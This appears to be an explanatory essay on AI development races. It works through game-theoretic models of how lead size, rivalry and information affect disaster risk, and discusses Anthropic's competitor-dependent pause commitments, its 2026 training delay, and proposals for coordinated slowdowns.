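The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill. If µ is 3, it can make up only a third of that difference.

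### Two teams

Suppose there are two teams, and µ and *e* both equal 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and since winning is worth *s*, it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain equals the loss when *s* is one half, so the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

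If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, which puts its average safety level at one-third, so the chance of a disaster is 67 per cent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team wins, and its safety depends only on how far ahead it is:

leader's safety = capability gap / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

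Suppose the gap is 0.3 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its rival could win with a level just under 0.1. The rival would then have a small chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's victory. If the leader chose 0.3, the rival would have to drop every precaution to catch up and would gain nothing. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the rival now gets some value from the leader's success and has less reason to take risks.

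The next table gives the chance of a disaster for three pairs of teams, with *e* at 1.

| Capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 50% | 55% | 95% |

A close rival makes the leader reckless only if the leader knows the rival is close. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance of a disaster is 67 per cent when each side knows both capabilities, the same as when each knows only its own. These averages change a good deal under other settings.

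| Setting | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 6, the risk of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

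Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that ignorance was always the safest condition. They suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret when skill matters a lot or enmity is high, but warned that this could make trust harder to build. Regular public rankings of AI companies since 2023 have moved the real race towards the last column, although the rankings' errors are often larger than the gaps between the leading models.

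The model doesn't measure leads in time, but its units can be roughly converted. A gap of 1 is just enough for the leader to take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none. Yudkowsky thought a careful project might need up to two years longer than a careless one. If two years of extra work made a project completely safe, and each month contributed equally, a four-month lead would be a gap of one-sixth. At full enmity, the leader would then accept a five-in-six chance of disaster. This figure is only an illustration, because each month of safety work is unlikely to contribute equally and Yudkowsky never claimed that two years would be enough.

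In the model, each team also knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. A team that wrongly believes its AI is safe will take fewer precautions than the model predicts, even with a long lead and friendly rivals.

### Rivals that are some way behind

A wider gap always makes the race safer in the two-team case with public capabilities, but not always in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In that model, two states race over many periods, and each state's knowledge grows partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait or build the technology, choosing either the most capable version it knows how to make or a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version gives a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster,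 which would hurt the two states alike.

In Stafford and colleagues' analysis, a state that is far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A state that is level can win without being reckless. The danger comes from a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy, because cutting corners on safety is its only real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before its rival tries something desperate. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.

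This complicates any plan to use a long lead for safety work. As the leader slows down, a hostile rival that had given up the race may get close enough to gamble on winning it. The leader would need to finish its safety work before then, or make the rival less hostile.

Better safety research can also increase the risk. Suppose a state has a powerful version of a technology with a 30 per cent chance of disaster and a weak version with a 5 per cent chance, and it uses the weak one. If researchers halve the danger of the powerful version, the state may switch to it and accept a 15 per cent chance of disaster, three times the risk it took before. Stafford and colleagues found that this effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they are more willing to use the dangerous version even before it is made safer. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the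 total risk.

### How openness uses up the margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers published their code and methods as soon as they could. He expected the final stage of the race to be closer, with more developers near the front, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in their computers and data. He thought this would remove two options that a leader would otherwise have.

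A leader with close rivals could not pause for safety work. Bostrom gave the example of a control method that takes six months to design, install and test, and that nobody can start on until the rest of the AI works. The leader needs a six-month lead to add it. If several rivals are close, at least one of them will probably go ahead without it.

The leader also could not use a safety method that makes its AI worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With efficiency improving three- to fourfold a year, making up for that slowdown would take about three to four years, and no company has had a lead close to that long. Bostrom thought a large coalition with far more computing power might be able to tolerate the slowdown for a while and use the time to agree on worldwide limits.

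Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control the most powerful AI, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would make any of them safe, because developers who share code may also share its flaws. He favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's goals, which lets outsiders help and supervise without giving rivals a faster route to AGI.

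In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom counted only the interests of people already alive, many of whom will die of age or disease if superintelligence comes late. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A developer with a close rival would then be pausing when it had the most to lose by waiting.

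### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's September 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready before a model reached the next level of capability. Many readers believed Anthropic had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing.

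Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a promise that depends on competitors. It applies if two things are true:

1. Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model.
2. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

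In February, the policy defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, instead included any model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualified if AI progress had at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Progress at the old speed would not meet this second condition, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

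Neither version defines "significant". Anthropic gives no number of months and does not say whether it would measure the lead in time or in capability. It also leaves "soon" undefined. It admits that it will often have too little information to know whether the condition applies and will have to use its judgement.

The wording makes the obligation harder to start than to end. It starts only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would rarely have that evidence, because competitors have strong reasons to hide their best models and can be close behind. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

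A pause also uses up the lead that justifies it. If competitors keep working at the same speed,

longest required pause = lead − shortest lead that counts as significant

If Anthropic had a four-month lead and the threshold were two months, it would have to wait at most two months. If the threshold were six months, it would not have to wait at all. Leads between the top companies have mostly lasted one to four months since early 2024, so whether the promise has any effect depends on the threshold, which is undefined.

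Anthropic's second promise applies even if it has no lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that the competitor has contained the risk, it will match those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary. Together the two promises cover three of the four possible situations.

| | Every close rival is careful | At least one close rival is careless |
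|---|---|---|
| **No rival will soon have such a model** | Delay while the lead is significant | Delay while the lead is significant |
| **A rival has one or soon will** | Match the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary | No promise to delay |

In the top row, "close" can only mean the nearest rivals, since no rival is about to reach the same level. The bottom right cell describes the situation that worried MIRI most.

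### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. The company said that if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

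The argument is sound if rivals are close and careless, but every developer can use it. If five companies each refuse to stop because the other four might not, all five continue, even if they would all prefer a general pause. Anthropic called this a collective action problem and responded with industry-wide recommendations, but said it could not commit to following them alone.

The change also requires Anthropic to explain its decisions more fully. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead with a dangerous model, but they would let outsiders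 see what it believed about its lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who took significant responsibility for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

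Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what an earlier essay on such commitments meant. One noted that the essay relied on government policy and mentioned escape clauses. Another replied that the essay's promise to delay "if needed" would be strange if it meant, without saying so, "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both readings seem fair. A company that wanted credit for an unconditional promise should have expected anger when the promise turned out to have conditions.

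In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the version of its policy in force from July, the company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises about competitors do not cover. Rivals and regulators can't rely on this statement because it doesn't commit the company to anything.

### Six weeks in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy apparently did not require. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computer clusters to make its models harder to steal. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision.

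Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, and nearly as long as the median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's ranking (seven weeks).

Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rule is meant to keep AI from improving itself without people following what it does. The wait delays little research today. If AI made research 20 times faster, 14 days would hold up about nine months of progress at the current pace, and the company would be under pressure to drop the rule when it mattered most.

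The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares jumped on the news, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is encouraging, but investors might react differently to a delay that let a competitor take the company's customers.

### Who has to slow down

A company that slows down alone can spend only its lead over the next company. If it is four months ahead and needs a year of safety work, its rival passes it after four months. If both companies slow down for the year, the first is still four months ahead at the end and has spent none of its lead. A third developer that refuses to join, seven months behind the first, would catch up after seven months, so the general rule is

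time for safety work = lead over the nearest developer outside the agreement

Unlike a unilateral slowdown, one that includes everyone able to build AGI doesn't need a lead. There are no outsiders to catch up, so it can last as long as its members keep the agreement.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, graded plans by how much time the people in charge would be willing and able to spend on safety work.

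| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The American government, which makes the lead a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | Perhaps 10 to 30 concerned people inside the leading company | Almost none |

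Under plan D, the concerned staff would have only a few per cent of the company's computers for safety work while the race continued. The measured leads of individual companies since 2024 fall in the lower half of plan C's range or below it. The extra time for safety that MIRI estimated, up to two years, would require at least plan B.

Amodei's proposals fall between plans A and B. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown that would add a year or two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its three steps: outside evaluators in every company, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

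According to Mathur, he put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, and Epoch AI's average was seven months. If only American companies slowed down, an extra year would use up that whole lead, and an extra two years would leave them behind. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, or export controls that widen the gap considerably. Restrictions that China sees as an attempt to hold it back could also make it less willing to agree to slow down.

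Amodei still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that America's lead over China was larger than Amodei thought, especially if China had to push the technology forward by itself instead of following. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Fear of losing a lead is no reason to oppose such a pause, so Amodei's only remaining objections would be the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety. Thezvi saw little argument for that confidence.

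Other proposals would allow more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread superintelligence development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Amodei preferred rules that companies would follow while they kept developing. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says he wants American law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI. If every American company had to wait 90 days, none would fall behind another, but the United States would lose three months of its lead over China with each generation.

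In a coordinated slowdown, no member needs a lead, but each must be able to see that the others have slowed down. This means sharing the kind of information that made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. That result assumes the teams are still racing, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams could also agree to take more care than the race would otherwise allow.

A lead would still help protect the leader if another member of the agreement cheated. If a member secretly returned to full speed and the others took two months to notice, a leader that had been four months ahead would still be in front. A leader that had been one month ahead would have been overtaken, and fear of this might keep it from signing in the first place.
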